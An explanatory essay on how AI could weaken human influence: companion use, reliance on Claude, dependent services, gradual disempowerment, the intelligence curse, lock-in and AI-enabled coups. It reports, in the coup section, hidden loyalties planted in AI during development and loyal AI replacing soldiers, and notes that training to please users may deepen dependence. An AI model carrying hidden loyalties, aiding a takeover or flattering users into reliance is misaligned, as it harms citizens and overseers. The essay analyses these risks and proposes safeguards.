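*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a November 2026 Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not replaced friends for most of them. *New youth study points beyond phones in New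 York’s mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study that linked young people's well-being more strongly to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits, so a difficult home could explain both loneliness and attachment to a chatbot.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones on four-level scales. At the severe level of reliance, a user cannot function without AI and might write, "I can't get through my day without you." More than one in 10,000 conversations reached this level. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, were more common, appearing in about one in 300. The ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's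 rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

The study also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of this, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. A few came back and said they regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The study found evidence in 0.018 percent of conversations that users had acted against their own values. This is probably an underestimate, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the AI.

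Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than average. A company that trains its AI to please users could therefore increase their dependence without intending to. Sharma and colleagues add that people may simply have a lasting wish to defer to someone. The data come from separate conversations and don't follow anyone over time, so the researchers can't establish that Claude made people dependent.

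### Services that cannot run without AI

The studies above test individuals, but a service can become dependent on AI even if no individual loses any skill. Suppose 100 doctors each examine 1,000 patients a year, and AI later allows each to examine 2,000. Fifty doctors can now do the same work, so the hospital system could sensibly let the number fall to 50 as doctors retire and spend the savings on treatment. If the AI then becomes unavailable, the remaining doctors can examine only 50,000 of the 100,000 patients, even if they are as skilled as before.

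Lost or missing skills make the shortfall worse. If 20 of the 50 trained with AI and never learned to work without it, only 30,000 patients can get an examination. In general,

unaided capacity = number of workers who can still work alone × cases each can handle alone.

Managers can easily miss the decline, because the number of patients examined stays the same as long as the AI works. The problem also stays hidden until the people who trained before AI retire. By then there may be few experts left to teach replacements, and training takes years. These numbers are only an illustration, but a real service could do the same calculation with its own staffing records and a test of how well its staff work without AI.

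When people depend on AI for many services, it also matters who controls those services. Sharma and colleagues connect individual reliance on AI to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

### The mathematicians' complaint

In mathematics, the promise of faster discovery is already coming true. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a reward of $1 million each. Gans (2026) remarks in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians were worrying about how the solution had come about during what should have been one of the discipline's most exciting weeks.

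That month 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists fear that this process will break down if AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, often with a rushed write-up. They also point out that teachers often give students problems mainly to develop their skills.

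This combines two kinds of dependence. Established mathematicians might stop practicing, and students might never learn. The declaration argues that this danger exists but doesn't measure it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example of what students could lose. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers. The attempt failed, but it led Gowers to discover a rule about the differences between successive powers and, because of that, to understand the theory of polynomials much better later.

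Gowers started with the case of cubes, which Euler had proved more than 200 years earlier. So people can still learn by trying to solve a problem that has already been solved. But Gowers learned because he didn't know about the proof and kept working, which may be harder for a child who can ask AI for the answer.

Gowers nevertheless refused to sign, because some mathematicians care most about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that end. To them, the declaration mistakes the means for the goal. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further replies. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce. AI has become very good at the work that universities reward. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician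 at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that building on computer-checked AI proofs continues this practice.

Nguyen is right that a mathematician doesn't need to understand every step of a proof to use its result. But somebody still has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the formal statement the computer checked means what people think it means. If too few people learn enough mathematics to do this, society will have many correct theorems but little idea of what to do with them.

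### When dependence is harmless

People have given up skills before and been better off. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Some people probably did memorize less, but writing let them keep far more knowledge than anyone could remember. Calculators made long division by hand mostly unnecessary and left more time for other mathematics. Nguyen adds that finding the exact time and one's longitude used to take great expertise, and that nobody misses that expertise now that atomic clocks and satellite navigation provide both.

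The lack of mourning is weak evidence, though, because people may not notice what they have lost. Gans recalls going to the library for one book and finding a more useful one beside it. Online search ended these accidental discoveries. For a time, libraries offered a feature for browsing virtual shelves, but Gans never used it.

Sharma and colleagues propose a better test, which is whether a person can still see the world accurately, judge it by their own values and act on those values. Someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars can still do all three, so they do not consider that loss disempowering. Losing a skill that is essential to any of the three would be. The test works well for individuals, but for a society we also need to know whether people can go back to working without the AI, whether many users would be in trouble at once if it failed, and whether anyone can check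 its output.

Giving up a tool is easy if people can relearn the skill it replaced before the lack of that skill does serious harm. Someone without a calculator can relearn long division in a few days, but a hospital can't train a specialist that quickly.

Failures that affect everyone at once matter because people can usually cope with a problem that affects only some of them. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics has to close one day in 100, for unrelated reasons. On an average day ten are closed, and the other 990 can take their patients. If all the clinics depend on one AI system that fails one day in 100, the average number of closures is the same, but all 1,000 close on the same day and none is open to take the others' patients.

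People need to be able to check an AI system's output to notice when something is wrong with it. An outage is obvious, but a system that slowly gets worse, or makes the same subtle mistake everywhere, can do harm for a long time if its users no longer know what a right answer looks like.

| Reliance | Can people go back? | Could many users be in trouble at once? | Can people check the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
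| Calculators | Yes, with a little practice | Unlikely, since each device works separately | Yes, with an estimate or a second device |
| Satellite navigation | Yes, but older methods take training | Yes, if the satellites or signals fail | Often, with landmarks or a map |
| AI polyp detection | Perhaps soon after it is gone, if enough doctors remain | Yes, if clinics use the same software | Partly: a doctor can inspect a marked spot but may not notice a missed one |
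| AI coding | Yes, if enough programmers have learned to work alone | Yes, if companies use the same AI model | Only if they have the debugging skills to do so |
| AI proofs | Slowly, if fewer students train | Yes, if there is a flaw in a widely used proof checker | A computer can check the logic, but people must judge the meaning |
| AI companions | Depends on whether other relationships have survived | Yes, if a company changes or closes its product | Hard, since personal advice often has no single right answer |

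Satellite navigation, the favorite example of harmless dependence, does worst on failures that affect many users at once. It seems harmless largely because older methods still exist, so its safety depends on some people continuing to learn them. The same goes for AI in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a fall in unassisted performance only because the Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI. A clinic that used AI for every patient couldn't detect such a fall, and its doctors would get no practice working without it.

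## How could institutions weaken while people grow richer?

The managers of a clinic that depends on AI may still have good reason to treat patients well. A different harm could arise if organizations stopped needing people. Amodei fears that ordinary people would lose their leverage over government if the economy no longer needed them. They could lose influence over employers and media companies in the same way, even while AI made them richer.

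*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a loss could become permanent. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe involved a sudden takeover by systems that had escaped human control. This one could happen even if AI systems follow people's directions, according to *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The argument therefore applies even to visions in which developers have solved alignment.

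### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments roughly serve human interests. They also produce wars and pollution, but 80,000 Hours notes that people have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived. Some of the controls that keep these systems serving people are explicit, such as voting and consumer choice. Others are implicit, because a society that relies on human work has to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders think of them.

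AI weakens the implicit controls by replacing the people whose work institutions depend on. The explicit controls may remain in law but lose much of their backing. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because the law requires it, and partly because officials, soldiers and workers might refuse to serve a government that ignored the result. If AI can do their jobs, their refusal matters much less.

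Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may amplify the faults institutions already have, because it pursues their goals more effectively. A company that wants people to watch more videos than is good for them can do only limited harm while its methods are crude.

Competition could weaken institutions even if nobody intends it. In 80,000 Hours' account, a financial firm adopts AI that trades better than people do, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Their success encourages competitors to follow. Signs of trouble might appear only much later, when the systems have become very good at pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

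### How a failure could spread

People would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. A corporate board could still overrule its AI, but doing so would lower the share price if the AI had the better strategy. Using this formal authority would become more and more expensive.

Culture has so far depended on people to make stories, songs and news as well as to enjoy them. AI can produce these in enormous quantities and adjust them to whatever holds attention. 80,000 Hours describes entertainment evolving into persuasion technology strong enough to affect political outcomes.

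Governments could come to run key services with AI that officials do not understand well enough to change. The result might be a very efficient bureaucracy in which citizens have no real say.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. For example, a company that grows rich by automating jobs could fund media that turn voters against taxing it, then spend the untaxed profits on more automation and media. But voters who still control their government could tax the company and break the cycle. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about which would happen faster, and the argument alone can't settle that.

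### A state that no longer lives on wages

An imaginary country of 10 million people shows how incomes could rise while bargaining power falls. Wage earners pay 40 percent of their wages in tax. AI then cuts total wages by three quarters but makes companies so profitable that government revenue doubles. The government spends the same amount on public services as before and divides the rest equally among residents. All the numbers are invented, and wages, revenue and spending are annual and adjusted for inflation.

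| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Tax on wages | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Tax on companies | $20 billion | $180 billion |
| Total revenue | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 80 percent | 10 percent |
| Public services | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Payments to residents | None | $100 billion |
| Average income per resident, after tax | $12,000 | $13,000 |

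The average resident is $1,000 better off, but $10,000 of the $13,000 now comes from the government.

Suppose that half the workforce goes on strike for a year. The direct loss to the government is

share of revenue lost = share of wages that stop × share of revenue from wages.

This is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, before AI and 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent, afterward. The real difference would be larger, because companies that need workers would also earn less and pay less tax during a strike, while companies that run on AI could carry on almost as usual.

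Meanwhile, the government has come to depend on the companies' taxes. If five of them pay equal shares of the company tax, each provides $36 billion, or 18 percent of all government revenue. Any one of them could then threaten to move abroad, which would cost the government more than three times as much as the strike.

Residents have not necessarily lost seven-eighths of their political power. Retired people pay little tax on wages, but politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions because retirees vote. As long as elections are fair, a government that stopped residents' payments could also expect to lose office. Residents might also have a legal right to the money, for instance through a public fund like the one OpenAI proposed. But they are in a weaker position if someone attacks those protections. Before AI, a government that canceled an election would have risked a strike it could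 not withstand. Afterward, residents would have to rely much more on courts, protests and the loyalty of officials.

### The resource curse

Some states already get much of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most depend on oil or minerals. Countries rich in such resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict a similar effect from AI that can replace human labor. Governments and companies would lose their incentive to invest in people, because people would no longer bring them a return.

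Schools are a good example. Governments pay for them partly because educated workers produce more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine argue that this reason would disappear if AI replaced those workers. Teaching jobs could then be at risk even if parents still wanted human teachers, which people often give as the reason teaching will remain a human job.

Resource-rich countries have a mixed record. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the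 wealth. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

Norway has done far better than either. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

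Even the economic half of the resource curse is in dispute. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, Frankel (2026) rejects the assumption that rising oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing, citing experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway. This is a reason not to treat the curse as a law, though it does not address whether resource income makes governments less accountable.

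The comparison should make citizens of established democracies more hopeful than citizens of autocracies. But oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue, and people still do the work in the rest of the economy, the civil service and the army. So even Norway doesn't show what happens to a democracy that hardly needs its citizens' labor.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for this reason, and also because oil runs out, which gives governments a motive to develop other industries. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would work as it did in Oman, since AI surveillance could detect organizers early and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. Oil states need foreign customers, but Drago and Laine suggest that AI-run companies could mostly trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another, so ordinary people would lose their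 influence as consumers too.

### Institutions that weaken from within

Institutions could also decay under leaders who mean well. Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue this in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, where they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press.

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education, not organizations like hospitals and schools. People maintain these norms through daily work together, and also revise them. For example, the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the polio vaccine succeeded. Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages this ability to adapt in three ways.

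AI undermines expertise. When one employee takes over from another, the new employee learns the job and adjusts it to new circumstances. If AI takes over instead, that transfer stops. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI makes mistakes people must find and repair, and that it rarely has original ideas. Both claims are about what AI can do, and the second is hard to maintain now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics. But the loss of expertise doesn't depend on either claim, because it happens even when AI is right.

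AI also cuts short decision-making. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that the cost of care has risen, not which rule was responsible. Nobody can then argue that the rule is unfair or should have an exception. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be an error in the warning system. They doubt that AI would provide such moral courage. People who refuse an order or expose wrongdoing risk their careers, and colleagues take them seriously partly because of that risk.

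Finally, AI isolates people from one another. Colleagues who deal mainly with an agreeable machine get less practice in handling disagreement, which institutions need to change. The evidence for this is thin. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI-generated work that makes more work for others, in which 42 percent came to see the sender as less trustworthy. The survey covered reactions to bad output, so it is little evidence about the effects of AI that works as promised.

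Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded by asking "relative to what?" In the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with ideal institutions. Real courts and universities fall well short of that ideal. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help.

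Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time. They also discuss a proposal to use AI in bureaucracies only where people remain accountable, can check that it works and do not lose legitimacy. They reply that organizations under pressure to save time and money tend to weaken such safeguards. This is plausible, but if they are right, the harm depends on budgets and rules, which people can change, as well as on the design of AI.

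Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for the law journal Jotwell in April 2026, thinks its great strength is treating institutions as social processes rather than machines for producing results. He also suspects that AI is speeding up an older decline. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of its separate opinion section, who later lost his job. Horwitz sees this as a sign that people had stopped respecting institutional roles well before chatbots arrived.

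### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers what could happen if several such problems arrive together. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact. Bales's model makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the total could be catastrophic. In symbols, with H for the amount of harm and A and B for two of its causes,

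H(A and B together) is much greater than H(A alone) + H(B alone).

The hospital system imagined earlier, with 100,000 patients, fits this pattern. If its staff has shrunk and partly lost the ability to work without AI, every patient still gets examined as long as the AI runs. The same is true if a cyberattack disables the AI while all 100 original doctors are still there and able to work alone. But if both happen, the doctors can examine only 30,000 patients a year, and the other 70,000 go without. Neither problem alone causes missed examinations, so a tester who checked them one at a time would approve the system. Such attacks are a real danger, and Bales notes that the WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

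The model covers disinformation, weapons, surveillance, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Many of these involve misuse or failure, but surveillance and unemployment could result from AI that works as its owners want. The two together would be worse for citizens than either alone, because unemployment would take away workers' power to strike and surveillance would make it harder to organize in other ways.

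Bales assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. These conditions are close to what many optimists expect, so the model is a useful test of their visions. But Bales aims only to show that a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, as NASA investigates possible failures of a space mission, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. Benefits can interact too, and AI that improved both cybersecurity and public services might prevent several harms at once.

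### Could people keep their influence?

Voters may resist losing power. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes the risks worse. In a real society, people notice what is happening to them and organize against it. Job losses could lead to new unions, parties and laws that would slow automation. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

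This objection identifies a real gap, but it doesn't remove the danger. People can bargain with strikes and taxes while employers and governments still need them, but they have much less to bargain with once AI has replaced most of their work. The process 80,000 Hours describes is dangerous partly because its early stages look like success, so people have little reason to resist when resistance would work best. Jedlička also doesn't expect resistance to lead smoothly to a good outcome. The expectation of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the AI exists, just as a rumor can ruin a sound bank by making people withdraw their money.

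Another objection is that some people might keep their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once their labor has no economic value, but doubts that the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies would lose theirs if their AI systems faithfully serve them. On this view, power would likely be concentrated in a small number of people rather than lost by everyone.

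Replying to a similar objection in an online discussion, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper agreed with much of it but could still picture serious disempowerment without an AI takeover, and thought protections would first break down over AI rights. Owners might also lose control, as in the example of the corporate board that cannot afford to overrule its AI. But the board would probably still receive the profits, and it could accept a lower share price. The case that ordinary people could lose power is therefore much stronger than the case that everyone would.

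The distinction matters for the remedy, though it may mean little to someone who has lost their influence. Spreading ownership of AI widely would protect many people if power would pass to the owners, but if owners would lose control too, shares in an AI company would provide an income with little influence.

The most hopeful objection is that aligned AI would help people keep their influence. Someone with a faithful and very capable assistant could ask it where current trends were leading and how to join with others to change them. 80,000 Hours lists this as a reason to think the problem might solve itself. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and compete with other AI systems, but they do not think this will happen automatically.

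An assistant that does what its user wants may not be enough to protect institutions, because one person's wants can conflict. A user might want to protect democracy in the long run but prefer not to hear about it on any given day, and an obedient assistant could go years without raising it. An assistant can also help a million people agree on a demand, but if the government needs neither their work nor their taxes, and can safely ignore their votes, their agreement will not make it act. Aligned AI would help most if people used it while the government still needed their work, taxes and votes.

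Some people question whether a loss of human influence would be bad. 80,000 Hours describes one future in which benevolent AI manages society and people flourish, and another in which humanity willingly hands control to AI systems it considers worthy successors. The organization worries that people would instead give up control unintentionally, in a way few would endorse. It says it is very uncertain how likely any of these outcomes is.

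### What could people measure now?

Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics, and for plans to identify warning signs. Government revenue is easy to start with because finance ministries already publish it. According to Drago and Laine, company taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. They would see a sign of the intelligence curse if such countries' revenue began to look like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia, where about 75 percent of revenue comes from oil. Revenue figures could fail to reflect the danger if companies grew rich but avoided tax, so the share of national income that goes to wages is also worth tracking.

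Employment data can give an earlier signal. Hernæs uses Norwegian administrative records to compare occupations by how exposed they are to AI, and updates the results on a public dashboard every month. Since October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, employment has grown by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. For young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, the estimated relative decline is about zero, though the estimate is imprecise. These figures show no sign of a collapse in demand for labor in Norway, but they don't measure whether people who still have jobs are losing influence.

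An agency that uses AI could record how often officials overrule it, how many appeals succeed, and whether anyone on the staff can explain a randomly chosen decision. If officials rarely overrule the AI, it may be right, or they may have stopped checking. To find out which, the agency could insert a few cases with deliberate errors and count how many the officials catch.

Political influence is harder to measure. Researchers could list decisions on which most voters wanted one thing and the largest AI companies another, and see which side got its way. A single defeat for voters would mean little, because governments have often sided with business, but a steady rise in such defeats over several years would be a warning. Perlman's question is a reason to start keeping all these records early. A court that adopts AI without first recording how long its cases take and how often its judges make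 mistakes won't be able to tell whether AI has made it worse.

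## What would make a bad arrangement hard to reverse?

People may learn from good records that an arrangement is harming them but still be unable to change it. Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse, and it comes in degrees.

In the mildest cases, people can leave an arrangement if they pay enough. A hospital that has built its records and staff training around one company's AI could switch to another company's, but switching would take money and disrupt care. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses game theory to argue that high exit costs could keep people using AI even as its benefits to them shrink. Buildings and machines add to these costs. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, notes that AI infrastructure is difficult to change later because it is expensive and long-lasting.

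An arrangement is worse if the people affected cannot leave it at all. Citizens of a dictatorship may have no way to remove the dictator, even though the dictator could call a free election tomorrow. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that defining lock-in as a state nobody could escape would exclude cases where rulers could change society but never will.

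At the extreme, an arrangement could last for centuries or far longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines a feature of the future as locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Human extinction would count, and so would a world war that decided which country's values prevailed for good.

### How early chance can settle the outcome

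Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because their makers learn from experience and users can share what they know. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. The economist Brian Arthur showed how increasing returns can lock a market into an inferior technology (*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, 1989; earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, 1983).

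Suppose that schools choose between two AI tutors, A and B, one school at a time and in random order, and keep what they choose. Half are primary schools, which prefer A, and half are secondary schools, which prefer B. A tutor is worth two points more to the next school for each school that has already adopted it. This example has the same structure as Arthur's, with invented numbers.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
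|---|---|---|
| To a primary school | 10 + 2 × schools using A | 7 + 2 × schools using B |
| To a secondary school | 7 + 2 × schools using A | 12 + 2 × schools using B |

If the first three schools happen to be primary schools, they all choose A. A secondary school that comes next would get 7 + 6 = 13 points from A and only 12 from B, so it chooses A too, as does every school after it. If the first two are secondary schools, they choose B. The next primary school would then get 7 + 4 = 11 points from B and only 10 from A, so it and every later school choose B too.

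A therefore wins once it leads by three schools, and B once it leads by two. Until then, each new school moves the lead by one in either direction with equal probability, like a gambler betting on coin tosses. The standard result for such a gambler gives

chance that A wins = lead B needs / (lead A needs + lead B needs) = 2 / (3 + 2) = 40 percent.

But B would be better overall. If every school used B instead of A, each secondary school would gain five points and each primary school would lose three, for a total gain of 1,000 points across 1,000 schools. The schools still end up with A four times in ten, even though each one makes the best choice available to it.

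Almost every school can end up worse off if the tutors improve at different rates as more schools use them. Suppose tutor A is worth 10 points to any school, plus one for each school already using it, and tutor B is worth 8, plus three for each. The first school chooses A, and so does every later one, because B never gets a first user. From the third school on, each would have been better off if every school had chosen B.

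Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo such an outcome. In the first example, when A has just won by three schools to none, a subsidy of slightly more than one point would persuade the next secondary school to choose B. After another 100 schools have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 201 points. The subsidy needed is smallest when schools have the least experience of either tutor, which is another instance of the Collingridge dilemma.

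The model leaves out a good deal, including schools' ability to wait and see which tutor does better and companies' ability to cut prices to win them over. Arthur also noted that two technologies may share a market if the benefit of extra users levels off. Some lock-in is harmless, such as the direction clock hands turn. A clock made in 1433 for Florence's cathedral has hands that turn counterclockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550.

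AI agents may be even more easily swayed than people by chance differences in early choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had AI agents recommend songs from a list of 48 they didn't know, judging by titles and lyrics. For each of 13 AI models, one group of agents chose independently. Sixteen other groups could see how many recommendations each song had received so far, and half of these groups saw the most popular songs listed first. The same song could succeed in one group and fail in another. For all 13 models, when popular songs were listed first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent group did.

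The AI agents were less able to correct themselves than people in an earlier experiment, whose choices moved back toward the better-liked songs over time. The comparison is rough, because people heard the music and the agents only read the words. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs topped the list. The danger to a society where AI agents choose products for people may therefore shrink as the agents improve, but even the human level of herding is enough for early chance to matter.

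### When AI and its users learn from each other

Beliefs can also reinforce themselves. AI companies train their models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some beliefs from the models' answers, and those beliefs then enter the training data for the next models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop reduces the variety of people's beliefs and could lock in false ones.

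Their mathematical model has one AI and a number of users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which bases its estimate on what the users believe. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own opinions a second time when they hear them back. Let N be the number of users and the AI together, a the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and b the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if

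(N − 1) × a × b > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the left side is 0.81, and the estimates approach the truth as measurements accumulate. With both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21, and the group becomes confident of a wrong answer. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error is, and it assumes that users never realize the AI is repeating their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and that fact-checking, or AI that learns from sources other than people, could pull beliefs back toward the truth.

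They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played people with opinions on four contested topics from an online debating forum, including whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which summarized their views back to them. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but the simulated people were told to consult and trust the authority, and they received no new evidence about the world. A small model may also exaggerate the effect, because Hashemi and colleagues found more herding among less capable models.

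The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a public website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in the users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, so there was no general decline.

The more telling test compared the trend in variety before and after the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. Variety began to fall faster after all three switches for which there were data, although one of these results depended on how the researchers measured variety. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety, but only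 two of the results were statistically significant.

This supports the claim that new versions of a chatbot can narrow what people write to it. It is much weaker evidence of lock-in, because the data don't show whether the users' beliefs were false, whether they held them outside their chats, or whether variety would have recovered. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and ask for randomized experiments. Part of the loop is also supported by de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, cited in *Doom Researching* (2026), which found that AI use makes people's ideas slightly more alike. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), researchers have yet to study the whole loop, in which people produce more uniform work with AI and that work becomes training data for the next AI.

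### When a few people control the AI

A small group with enough power could impose an arrangement without waiting for habits or beliefs to settle. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would make this easier, because people seizing power would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone with access to the systems during development could give them a hidden loyalty that would remain after governments came to rely on them. Or a company or government could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a takeover. All three require AI that works well and obeys somebody. The argument is based on past coups and on what AI could do, so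 it establishes a danger to guard against but not how likely it is.

The recommended safeguards include rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful AI for several bodies that can check one another. These safeguards have to be in place before a takeover, because anyone who seized power would control the auditors.

Past dictatorships have often ended, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign invasion, the death of leaders, rebellion and technologies that favored new values among the reasons. AI could weaken several of these at once. A government with an army of loyal AI systems would have no human soldiers to mutiny, and one that dominated the world would have no foreign enemy strong enough to invade.

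Longer lives could also make a bad arrangement harder to reverse. MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of values and power structures, and Amodei's vision includes lifespans of about 150 years. The size of the effect is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who estimates that the average dictator would rule for only four more years without aging, because most lose power for other reasons first.

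### Institutions that never change their goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could make an institution stable for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Their three premises are about whether the institution can store a goal, pursue it and survive.

The institution first has to preserve its goal exactly. Written constitutions leave a lot open, because nobody can ask the drafters about cases they didn't foresee. The institution could instead store an AI system that had learned its founders' views in detail, and consult it about new cases. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

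Copying protects the stored system from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, and the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail, so the chance of an error is at most

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it falls to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

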